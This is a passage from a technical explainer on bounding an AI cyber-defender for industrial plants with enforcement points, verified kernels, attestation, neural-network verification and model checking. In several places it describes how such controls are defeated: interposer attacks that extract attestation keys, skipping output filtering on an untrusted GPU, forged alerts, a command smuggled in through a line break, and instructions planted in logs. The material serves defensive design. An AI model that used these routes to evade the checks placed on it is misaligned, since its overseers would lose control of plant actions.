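CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, prevents this by replacing ordinary memory addresses with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory the program may use, and permissions such as reading or writing. The processor checks every access against the capability and would stop the program at the 65th byte. A program can narrow a capability but not widen it. If a program tries to forge a capability by overwriting its bytes, the processor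 marks the result as invalid.

Engineers can use CHERI capabilities to separate the code that reads logs from the policy, even within one program, but they still have to trust the software that hands out the first capabilities. Stopping the program after a memory error also takes the enforcement point out of service until it restarts, so an attacker who finds such an error can cause an outage. CHERI does not prevent prompt injection, because a malicious sentence can fit within a 64-byte buffer.

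### A kernel with a proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor. In mainstream systems, it contains tens of millions of lines of code, and an error in it can expose every program. A microkernel keeps only the essentials, such as separating programs' memory and controlling which programs can exchange messages. Device drivers and other services run outside it with fewer privileges.

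The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes several connected proofs about it:

- **Functional correctness.** The C code does what its formal specification says. This rules out crashes and memory errors in the kernel, for example.
- **Integrity.** A program can't change data unless it has permission.
- **Confidentiality.** A program can't learn another program's data unless it has permission.
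- **Availability.** A program can't use up memory that belongs to another.
- **Binary correctness.** The machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Not every processor has every proof. seL4's *Verified Configurations* and newer announcements from Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, give this picture for the main versions:

| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
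|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No | No |

Time budgets matter for an enforcement point with a deadline. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use two microseconds of processor time in every ten, so a flood of messages can't make it use more than 20% of the processor. The proof of time budgets for 64-bit Arm is still in progress, and all the proofs apply to a single processor core.

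seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further conditions. The hardware must work as specified, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing, so one program might still learn something from how long another takes.

The assumption about direct memory access is especially important for an enforcement point. Most network cards can write to memory without going through the processor, and a misbehaving card could overwrite the kernel. Many computers have a unit that restricts such devices, but the verified configurations don't cover it. Engineers therefore have to verify the network card's driver or trust that unit.

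Developers have found errors in these gaps. The seL4 (2026) notes for version 16.0.0 describe a possible kernel crash on 32-bit Arm, in the handling of the processor's cache, which the proofs assume to be correct. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code outside the scope of the proofs and fixed security problems, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported, according to seL4. This record supports the proofs, since the problems were in areas they don't cover, but a plant with a verified kernel still has to install updates.

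The first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. AI is reducing this effort. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its Claude model had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proving selected security properties is usually easier than proving that a program meets its whole specification, but even the larger task may become practical for an enforcement point.

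### Hackers aboard a helicopter

The best-known test of seL4 comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its main demonstration was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, a team of professional hackers broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

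The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages:

1. They moved the existing software, which ran on Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step alone added no security.
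2. They split it into separate parts that could communicate only through a few narrow channels.
3. They rewrote the parts for communication, cryptography and mission control in a language that rules out many memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine.
4. They analysed what an attacker could do from each part.

*CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports that the same hackers then had six weeks of unrestricted access and couldn't break in. According to DARPA, they attacked the helicopter in flight in February 2017, with two test pilots aboard. This time they started with full control of the camera's virtual machine, and a USB stick also introduced a virus. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the aircraft's safe operation.

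The in-flight test is more informative for AI defenders because the hackers started it already controlling part of the system. The six weeks without a break-in may only mean that they missed a flaw. In a similar design, an AI defender could replace the camera software, the enforcement point could replace the mission manager, and a PLC could replace the flight computer. An intruder with full control of the defender's Linux system could then send false proposals, but couldn't edit the policy or reach the PLC directly.

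The mission manager still had to check the data it received from the camera, because seL4 controls which components may send messages but not whether the messages are true. According to the article, nobody had proved the whole system secure. The kernel proofs were linked only informally to the analysis of the aircraft. The method works best when separating the parts is enough to enforce the rule. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and run-time monitoring used alone.

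Some later DARPA work is relevant to infrastructure, although the test that Mills and colleagues describe used an army vehicle. Hackers who had broken into the vehicle couldn't make it do anything that its operator hadn't approved. DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme develops tools for repairing embedded software whose source code no longer exists, a common problem with old industrial controllers. Another programme, PROVERS, is funding the work on seL4's time budgets for 64-bit Arm.

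### Proving which program is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep a program's memory secret even from the operating system. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. An enforcement point could run in a TEE on the same server as the defender.

The PLC's gateway, which holds the PLC passwords, needs to know that it is communicating with the real enforcement point and not an imitation. Attestation provides signed evidence:

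1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enforcement program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code.
3. The gateway sends a new random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the random number and its firmware version.
5. The gateway checks the signature, the random number, and whether the fingerprint and version are on its approved list.
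6. If everything matches, the gateway opens an encrypted connection to the program and accepts its orders.

The encrypted connection also has to use a key that the report covers. Otherwise an attacker could pass on a genuine report and then take over the connection.

A valid report shows which program started, but not whether its rules are correct or whether someone has since exploited an error in it. The report also depends on software below the operating system. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. A gateway that rejected all unpatched firmware during those months might have no enforcement point whose commands it could accept.

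### The 2025 attacks

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat these protections using an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module and can observe or alter the traffic between them.

| Attack | What the interposer does | Systems in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Reads encrypted memory | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory accesses, so that the attacker can read and write protected data | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, older DDR4 memory |
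| TEE.fail | Reads encrypted memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, newer DDR5 memory |

WireTap exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. This lets an observer gradually build a dictionary. For example, a memory location that records only whether a PLC is running will show only two encrypted texts. Intel (2025) describes this method, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that it also works on newer Xeon processors.

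Researchers used the WireTap attack to obtain a secret attestation key from a machine that still had fully trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a program that isn't running in a TEE. TEE.fail can also extract attestation keys, which SecurityWeek notes attackers could use against Nvidia's protection for AI processors. An attacker could therefore buy a machine, extract its key and use it to deceive a gateway that accepts any genuine processor. Accepting only the processors installed at the plant would prevent this, but an attacker could still target those machines.

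AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is designed to resist. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system kernel, but an enforcement point in a TEE should keep working even when an attacker has that control.

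The attack is difficult in a locked, staffed control room and easier at an unattended substation. The Hacker News points out that someone could also fit an interposer before the machine is delivered. A TEE therefore protects better against an intruder on the network than against a dishonest contractor.

### Signatures that may expire

The security of attestation reports and signed commands depends on their cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most signature methods in use today, allowing an attacker to forge a command that the gateway would accept. The United States has published standards for post-quantum signatures, which should resist such attacks.

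Plants will probably be slow to switch to post-quantum signatures, since industrial equipment often stays in service for decades and some keys are built into the chip. These signatures are also larger. ML-DSA, one of the US standards, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the widely used Ed25519. A Modbus message over a network can hold only 260 bytes, so the signature would have to be sent separately or in a different protocol. Float switches and data diodes don't have this problem because they don't use cryptography.

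### A permit for each action

Two proposals from 2026 combine several of these mechanisms for AI agents. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes requiring a separate single-use permit for every consequential action. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires in March 2027. Such drafts are not standards, and the same caution applies to a separate draft on command authority in operational technology. Das, an independent inventor, has patent applications pending on parts of the design.

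The design checks each action twice. First, a protected component, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), checks the proposed action against the policy and issues a permit. The permit is tied to the exact action, its target, the current policy version and an expiry time, so a permit to restart one programmable logic controller (PLC) wouldn't work for another. Then a second component, placed where the action takes effect, checks the permit and cancels it before letting the action through, so that the permit can't be reused.

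The second check also catches changes made after approval, such as a new policy version, but it doesn't automatically catch changes in the plant. In Das's tests, a proposed action stays valid for ten seconds, and the example tank can take in 400 litres in that time. Unless the second component reads the level again, the first component should approve restarts only when the tank holds 7,600 litres or less, instead of 8,000.

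Das built a version in Python that passed all 58 of its tests. In one test, exactly one of 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same permit succeeded. Both checks together took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, not counting network delays or the action itself. But all the components ran as ordinary software in one environment, and a yes-or-no value stood in for attestation. The work therefore tests the logic of the permits, and Das acknowledges that it includes no hardware boundary or formal proof. If the program crashes after cancelling a permit, it may be unclear whether the restart went ahead.

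### Limiting what a model can write

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) moves the check into the language model's output. The system compiles the policy into a grammar of permitted actions. Before the model picks each token, the system sets the score of every token that would break the grammar to minus infinity, so those tokens have a probability of zero. With a suitable grammar, the model could write "reset HMI 1" but could never finish an order to reset a PLC.

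This method enforces only what the grammar can express. If resetting HMI 1 is dangerous because the other HMI is already down, the grammar will allow the order unless someone recompiles the grammar with the new state. Sharma acknowledges that a permitted action can still be harmful, and that the system would then record it as compliant.

Sharma wrote a simplified model of the design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a tool to check every state the model can reach. The model had one agent, three possible actions and 324 distinct states, none of which allowed a forbidden action. This check is useful for finding errors in the logic, but it doesn't cover the real program or several agents acting at once. The paper sets a speed target of less than one millisecond but reports no measurements.

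The paper is also inconsistent about where the filtering happens. The architecture puts it inside a TEE and treats the graphics processor that runs the model as untrusted, but a later passage says the filtering runs on the graphics processor to save time. An attacker who controls the graphics processor could then skip the filtering, so the limit would no longer hold if the defender were compromised.

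In Sharma's healthcare example, the system repeats attestation every 60 seconds because doing it for every action would be slow. A new prohibition could take up to 59 seconds to apply, long enough for 2,360 litres to enter the example tank, although an emergency signal can shorten the delay. If the system can't reach the attestation service when the period ends, it blocks every action. Sharma prefers this to acting on an outdated policy, and recommends backup connections because an attacker could cause the outage deliberately. The risk is greater for an AI defender than for most agents, because the attacker who cuts the connection is the intruder it is trying to stop.

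## Proving properties of the learned defender itself

The mechanisms so far check only the proposer's outputs. Engineers could also try to prove properties of the proposer itself. A proposer that provably avoids certain bad proposals would trigger fewer refusals, and a refusal can leave an attack unanswered. Such proofs are realistic for a small neural network like the KTH policy, but not yet for a language model.

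### What a verifier checks

A trained neural network is a long formula with fixed numbers, so a program can analyze it like any other formula. A verifier checks whether an output property holds for every input in an input region. The input region is a set of inputs, such as "both probabilities are between 0 and 0.05", and the output property is a condition on the network's output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes two main approaches: searching for an input that violates the property, and calculating bounds on the output.

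Many of these networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its inputs using fixed weights and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and in each case its output is a linear function of its inputs. An exact method splits the problem into these cases and solves each one, until it either finds an input that breaks the property or proves there is none. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every network.

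Bound propagation passes the whole input region through the network layer by layer and calculates a range of values for each unit. The final range includes every possible output, but it may also include impossible ones. If the whole range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the region or a unit into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

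### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose x and y are the believed probabilities that the first and second tank processes are corrupted. A tiny network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)  
h₂ = ReLU(y − x)  
z = h₁ + h₂

and the defender resets everything if z is above 0.08. The engineers want to prove that this never happens when x and y are both at most 0.05.

| Part of the input region | h₁ | h₂ | z | Proved? |
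|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | No |
| x at least as large as y | 0 to 0.05 | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | Yes |
| x smaller than y | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | Yes |

The check in the first row fails because it allows both units to reach 0.05 at once. But h₁ reaches 0.05 only when x is 0.05 and y is zero, and h₂ only when x is zero and y is 0.05. Splitting the region in two removes this impossible combination, and the property holds in both halves.

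Modern verifiers can often avoid the split by writing each bound as a formula in the inputs. For any t between −0.05 and 0.05, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 0.05)/2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

z ≤ (x − y + 0.05)/2 + (y − x + 0.05)/2 = 0.05

The x and y terms cancel, which proves the property in one step.

### A property of the KTH policy

The KTH policy network has two hidden layers of 128 units and scores each of the seven actions. Judging from Le and Stadler's description, its input should be 34 probabilities: five for each of the three hosts, two for each tank process, and 15 for the attacker's last move. Such a network has about 22,000 weights.

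A useful property would be "never reset the whole plant when every component is believed clean with probability above 0.95". A verifier needs a more exact version:

- **Input region.** For each host, the probabilities of "exploited" and "inspected" add up to less than 0.05. For each tank process, the probability of "corrupted" is less than 0.05. The attacker's last move can have any probabilities.
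- **Output property.** At least one other action scores higher than "reset everything".

Testing can't settle this, because with 500 particles the filter can produce about 2.7 billion different beliefs about a single host, and the network takes beliefs about three hosts as input at once. A verifier can prove a property for all of these inputs together. Le and Stadler did not attempt such a proof, and they don't say what type of unit the network uses, but the leading verifiers handle the common types.

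The property only helps if the installed defender always takes the action with the highest score. During training, PPO turns the scores into probabilities and draws an action at random, so every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose a verifier proved that "keep watching" always scores 7 points higher than "reset everything" in this region. The usual conversion would make "keep watching" about 1,100 times as likely as "reset everything". A defender that drew from these probabilities 2,880 times a day could then reset the whole healthy plant two or three times daily.

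The proof would also take the belief as given, whether or not it is true. If heavy but legitimate traffic raised the believed probability of corruption to 60%, the input would fall outside the region the property covers, and the network could reset everything without violating the property. A rule such as "never stop the last running PLC" can't be stated for this network, because its inputs don't include which PLCs are running. The proof covers one decision at a time, so five separate resets over two and a half minutes would interrupt the same machines as "reset everything" without violating the property.

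Engineers do not need verification to ban an action unconditionally, because they can delete it from the list of seven actions. Verification is more useful when an action should remain available for some beliefs and not others.

### How far verifiers have come

Researchers compare verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The people who propose a set of problems choose its time limits, usually so that the whole set takes no more than six hours. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025, with 2,575 solved problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition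 (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24 between the two competitions, so the difference between the totals doesn't measure progress.

| Problems in 2026 | Network | Time per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 units, 5 inputs | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 128 hidden units, 30 inputs | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
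| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 weights | 10 min on average | 68 of 69 |
| Image classification (CORA) | 7 layers of 250 units, 784 or 3,072 inputs | 30 s on average | 152 of 180 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 weights, 3,072 inputs | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The KTH network is closest to the first two rows, so a verifier could probably settle the property within minutes. Some of the ACAS Xu problems took days when they were first introduced. The property may still turn out to be false, because "solved" includes finding a counterexample. In the safeNLP set, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false. A counterexample would at least give the KTH engineers a specific belief to add to the training data before they tried again.

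The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The winner also solved all 18 problems for an image network with 138 million weights, probably in part because some of the problems let only a few pixels vary. Properties over wide input regions are harder to prove. One set of problems involves proving properties over every state of a control system, and its systems have only two to six state variables. A property covering every possible KTH belief could therefore be much harder to prove than one about nearly clean beliefs.

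Verifiers themselves have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Another tool, ACT, solved all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. That result needs caution because the designers of that set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a wrong answer of "proved" might go unnoticed. ACT was wrong ten times on other sets. The organizers' long-term goal is for each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

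Rounding can also change whether a property holds. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not another. For a defender, engineers can allow for this by requiring another action to score higher by at least a small margin.

Writing a verifier is getting easier. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

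### Why language models are different

A verifier needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and for a language model the natural set is any text the attacker might write. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a proof is feasible only if a compact formal description covers the inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible log entries of 20 tokens.

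The other obstacle is model size. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to several language models with up to about two billion weights. They approximated the possible inputs by letting synonyms replace each word, and proved bounds on how far a simpler, easier-to-interpret network could differ from part of the model. They had to treat each layer separately because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also proves bounds for individual attention layers, in its case those of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards.

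The property might be false even if the verifier is fast enough to check it. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next word in 21% of cases.

Some properties of a language model are easy to state, for example "the output never contains an order to restart a PLC". But an enforcement point can guarantee that by checking the output. The properties that would really require looking inside the model are the ones that nobody yet knows how to state formally:

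- The model never follows an instruction that someone planted in a log.
- Its recommendation fits the evidence.
- Its explanation to the operator gives the real reason for its choice.

Proving the first property would require a formal distinction between describing an instruction and obeying it. If a log contains the text "disable the night operator's account" and the model proposes doing so, the proposal is the same whether the model obeyed the text or found other evidence that the account is compromised.

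The safeNLP problems suggest a partial solution. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier labels the list. The verifier checks the classifier for a box of lists around a known sentence and its paraphrases. A plant could put such a classifier in front of its defender to catch suspicious log entries. The proof would cover every list in the box, but a new paraphrase of a known attack could still fall outside it.

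### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another option is to train a decision tree, which is easier to check, to imitate the network's decisions. This is known as distillation. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the first tank's probability of corruption above 0.3?", that leads to an action. A tree with at most ten questions on any path has no more than 1,024 endings. To check the KTH property, a program would test whether any nearly clean belief can reach an ending marked "reset everything".

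*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) distilled a neural network that defended a simulated network of 45 machines. The resulting tree showed that the defender kept scanning the same local network in most situations and cleaned a workstation only after detecting malware. An operator would want to know about both habits, and an attacker might exploit the first by starting somewhere else.

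Such a tree only approximates the network. Even if the two agree 99% of the time, the network may do something dangerous in the remaining 1%, so a proof about the tree protects the plant only if engineers install the tree in place of the network, which may reduce performance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method, VIPER, that produced a tree as good as the original agent. In another study it covers, deeper trees came closer to the agent's performance but were harder to interpret. Depth matters less if a program checks the tree, since a tree with 20 levels still has only about a million leaves.

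An ordinary decision tree can't fully represent some policies. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tried to distil a defender designed for unfamiliar networks into such a tree, but the tree's questions were about particular machines, so it couldn't capture the whole policy. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) builds the defender as a readable behavior tree from the start, with learned components inside it. Engineers can check the order in which the defender considers its options, but they still have to verify or restrict the learned components.

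The KTH threshold rule already satisfies the property, because it never resets more than one machine at a time. The learned policy had lower costs than that rule in simulation, but it is unclear how much of this advantage a distilled tree would keep.

### Checking defender and attacker together

Probabilistic model checking can address whether the defender usually stops an attack, which a proof about single decisions doesn't show. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes it as a way to check automatically whether a model of a system meets a requirement about its behaviour over time. The model gives the probability of each step, and the checker calculates the probability of an outcome over all possible runs, without simulating them one by one.

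Suppose an intruder in the KTH network has scanned a host and still has to break in, inspect it and tamper with a tank. Each attempt to break in works half the time, and the other two moves always work. In each period, the defender has a 40% chance of resetting the host first, which ends the attempt. After breaking in, the intruder must survive two more periods, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If p is the probability of reaching the tank from the start, then

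p = 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × p)

which gives p = 0.154, or about 15%. An intruder who can try again after every reset will eventually succeed, and has an 81% chance of doing so within ten attempts. A useful requirement therefore needs a time limit. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) used one when it converted a trained agent and its learning adversary into a model of this kind. It asked a model checker called PRISM for the probability that the agent would reach its goal within 100 steps.

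The full KTH model would be small enough for model checking if the defender could see the true state. But the defender acts on its belief about that state, so the checker would have to track every combination of true state and belief. Engineers would need to group similar beliefs, and the result would apply only to the simplified model. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes model checking for a cyber defender and gives the same warning about its own simplified model.

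The result also depends on the attacker in the model. A calculation for Le and Stadler's three attackers would not cover a fourth. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an extension to stochastic games, in which the checker can search for the attacker's best strategy instead of assuming one. This gives a worst-case probability, but only over the moves that the model includes. In the example above, an intruder who could reach a PLC without going through a supervisory host would avoid the 40% risk of a reset.

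## What a proof leaves unproved

Policy engines, computed controllers and verified kernels all come with guarantees, and all the guarantees have conditions. Put together, the case for a formally constrained defender runs like this:

1. The specification captures what matters, so a defender that meets it does no unacceptable harm.
2. The model matches the plant.
3. The inputs are true.
4. The implementation is sound, and so is its trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.
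5. Therefore the defender does no unacceptable harm.

A proof shows that the defender meets the specification if premises 2 to 4 hold. It doesn't establish those premises, and it has no bearing on premise 1. If each of the four premises fails in 1% of incidents, the conclusion can fail in up to 4% of them, however rigorous the proof is.

### Acceptable outage at a hospital

A feeder is a power line that runs from a substation to a group of customers. Suppose an intruder is inside a substation whose feeder supplies a hospital. The defender can open the feeder's breaker to protect the transformer, but this cuts off the hospital's grid power for 30 minutes. Leaving the breaker closed gives the intruder a 10% chance of wrecking the transformer, which would cut off grid power for three days. The hospital's generator fails to start one time in 100, and when it fails, it stays off for the whole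 outage.

| Choice | Chance that the hospital goes dark | Average time in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Open the breaker | 1% | 18 seconds |
| Leave it closed | 0.1% | 4 minutes 19 seconds |

A specification that minimises the chance of losing power requires the breaker to stay closed, while one that minimises the average time without power requires it to open. Both are reasonable readings of "acceptable outage", and a verifier would certify either.

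Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that society's risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on guaranteed safe AI, Ammann counts the legitimacy of such choices among the unsolved problems. The hospital and the utility would have to agree before an attack, because nobody can deliberate during one, and their agreement would have to cover awkward cases such as a generator that is out for maintenance.

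The best reply is that every automatic defender already has an answer built in. Le and Stadler gave one when they set the penalty for a process reset at 3. If the answer is written down as a specification, the hospital can at least object to it. The specification also doesn't have to cover every decision. "Never open this breaker unless the generator is running" rules out the worst case and can leave the rest to a person. But a narrower rule gives less support to the conclusion, because a defender could obey this one and still do nothing while the transformer burned.

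### A modem missing from the register

Suppose a contractor has wired a cellular modem to a PLC for remote maintenance, and nobody added the modem to the asset register. A tool such as React-VEREFOO could prove that no outside traffic reaches that PLC. The proof would be correct for the network as recorded in the register, but an intruder could still reach the PLC through the modem.

Even a mostly accurate register can undermine a proof that depends on many entries. If 98% of entries are right and the errors are independent, a proof that uses 20 entries has a 33% chance of relying on at least one wrong one. A technician who moves a cable can also invalidate the proof without touching the defender. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that collecting complete data about the starting state is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real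 system.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model should, where feasible, include more than can really happen. If engineers assumed that any PLC might have an unknown outside connection, their proofs would still hold after the modem was discovered, but they could no longer count the firewall as a barrier.

Ammann also proposes checking at run time whether observations fit the model. This check would detect a new laptop on the supervisory subnet. But a modem wired directly to a PLC bypasses the plant's network, so the check would detect only its effects, such as a valve that moves without a recorded command.

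Test results, like proofs, depend on assumptions about the environment that may be wrong. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, but the result may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. An inaccurate model of the environment is therefore a reason for wider safety margins, but it gives little reason to prefer tests to proofs.

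### One forged alert in a verified pipeline

Suppose every component that defends the KTH network has a proof, and an intruder controls the engineering workstation.

1. The intruder sends a PLC 20 connection requests with HMI 1's address as the sender. The replies go elsewhere, but the intruder doesn't need them.
2. The detection system counts 20 requests from one address within a minute and correctly applies its rule for port scans.
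3. The proposer suggests isolating HMI 1.
4. The enforcement point confirms that HMI 2 is running and that the policy lets the defender isolate one HMI. It allows the action.
5. The gateway checks the enforcement point's attestation report and the permit for the action. Both are genuine.
6. The network switch disconnects HMI 1, and the log records each step accurately.

The only false claim is that HMI 1 sent the packets, and no step after the second checks it. The operators have lost one of their two screens, while the workstation behind the attack is still connected. An investigator who trusted the log would look at the wrong machine. Agent-Lock's rule for its most critical assets would hold no matter how many logs the intruder forged, but it wouldn't protect an HMI in a lower tier.

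The simplest remedy, applied before any policy, is a switch that ties each address to a physical port and drops packets that carry another machine's address. This stops the forgery, but an intruder who had broken into HMI 1 could deliberately run a noisy scan from it. The alert would then be true, and the isolation would still be what the intruder wanted.

### Corroboration, budgets and expiry

A defender can wait for a second sensor to agree before acting, but the second alarm adds little evidence if both alarms have the same cause, and an attacker can create that cause. For example, two detectors that read the same copy of the traffic will both accept the same forged packets.

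Software on HMI 1 that lists the connections it has opened would be a better second source, because the intruder can't alter the list without breaking into HMI 1. Unfortunately, an intruder who has done so can make the list look clean. If the policy requires both sensors to agree, a real intruder on HMI 1 can veto the isolation. The same trade-off appears with three sensors:

| Sensors that must report an attack | Sensors to control to cause a false isolation | Sensors to control to prevent a justified one |
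|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

If *k* of *n* sensors must agree, an attacker must compromise *k* of them to forge an alert and *n* − *k* + 1 to suppress one. Unless engineers add sensors, making one attack harder makes the other easier. A plant with three sensors might reasonably require an alert from any one of them to block an outside address, but from all three to restart a PLC.

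Action budgets and automatic expiry limit the damage from forged inputs without requiring the defender to identify them. Suppose the defender may isolate one of three supervisory hosts every ten minutes, and each isolation ends after five. The defender then never has more than one host isolated at a time, and it has a host isolated no more than half the time. Engineers can prove that both limits hold for every possible input, forged or not. With the budget alone, an intruder could get all three hosts isolated within 20 minutes.

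Both limits also help a real intruder. Someone could forge an alert against HMI 1 to use up the budget, then attack from the workstation. The KTH attacker needs two and a half minutes to corrupt a tank, and the defender couldn't isolate another host for ten minutes, so a person would need the power to approve an extra isolation. Expiry reconnects a compromised host after five minutes unless the defender resets it first.

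The three measures together are probably worthwhile for isolating an HMI. For restarting a PLC when the tank is nearly full, expiry is useless, and even a budget of one restart permits the overflow. The defence in that case is the limit on the water level, which depends on an accurate reading from the level sensor but not on any alert being true.

### Bugs around verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, which is notoriously hard to program correctly.

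| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which links the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A crafted request made a server run several commands instead of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications and tests of them | 2 | The specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once |
| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

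Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. In one case, a function from the proved code ran out of memory. The proof covered what the function computed but not how much memory it used.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines so that the server no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include discarding duplicates.

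An AI defender could have the same bugs. Suppose the enforcement point approves an order to block an address, and the text in the address field contains a line break followed by "reset PLC 1". A gateway that treats each line as a separate command will carry out both, although the enforcement point approved only the first. If the network duplicates a packet and the specification doesn't require each order to take effect only once, a PLC may restart twice.

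The study is still good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. The faulty interface components were typically a few hundred lines long, so developers know where to test. The team's testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are too few to estimate how many bugs a commercial product would have.

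### The CrowdStrike outage

Security software can also cause enormous damage even when no AI makes a decision. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update was a file of detection criteria for Falcon, the company's monitoring software, and contained no new program code.

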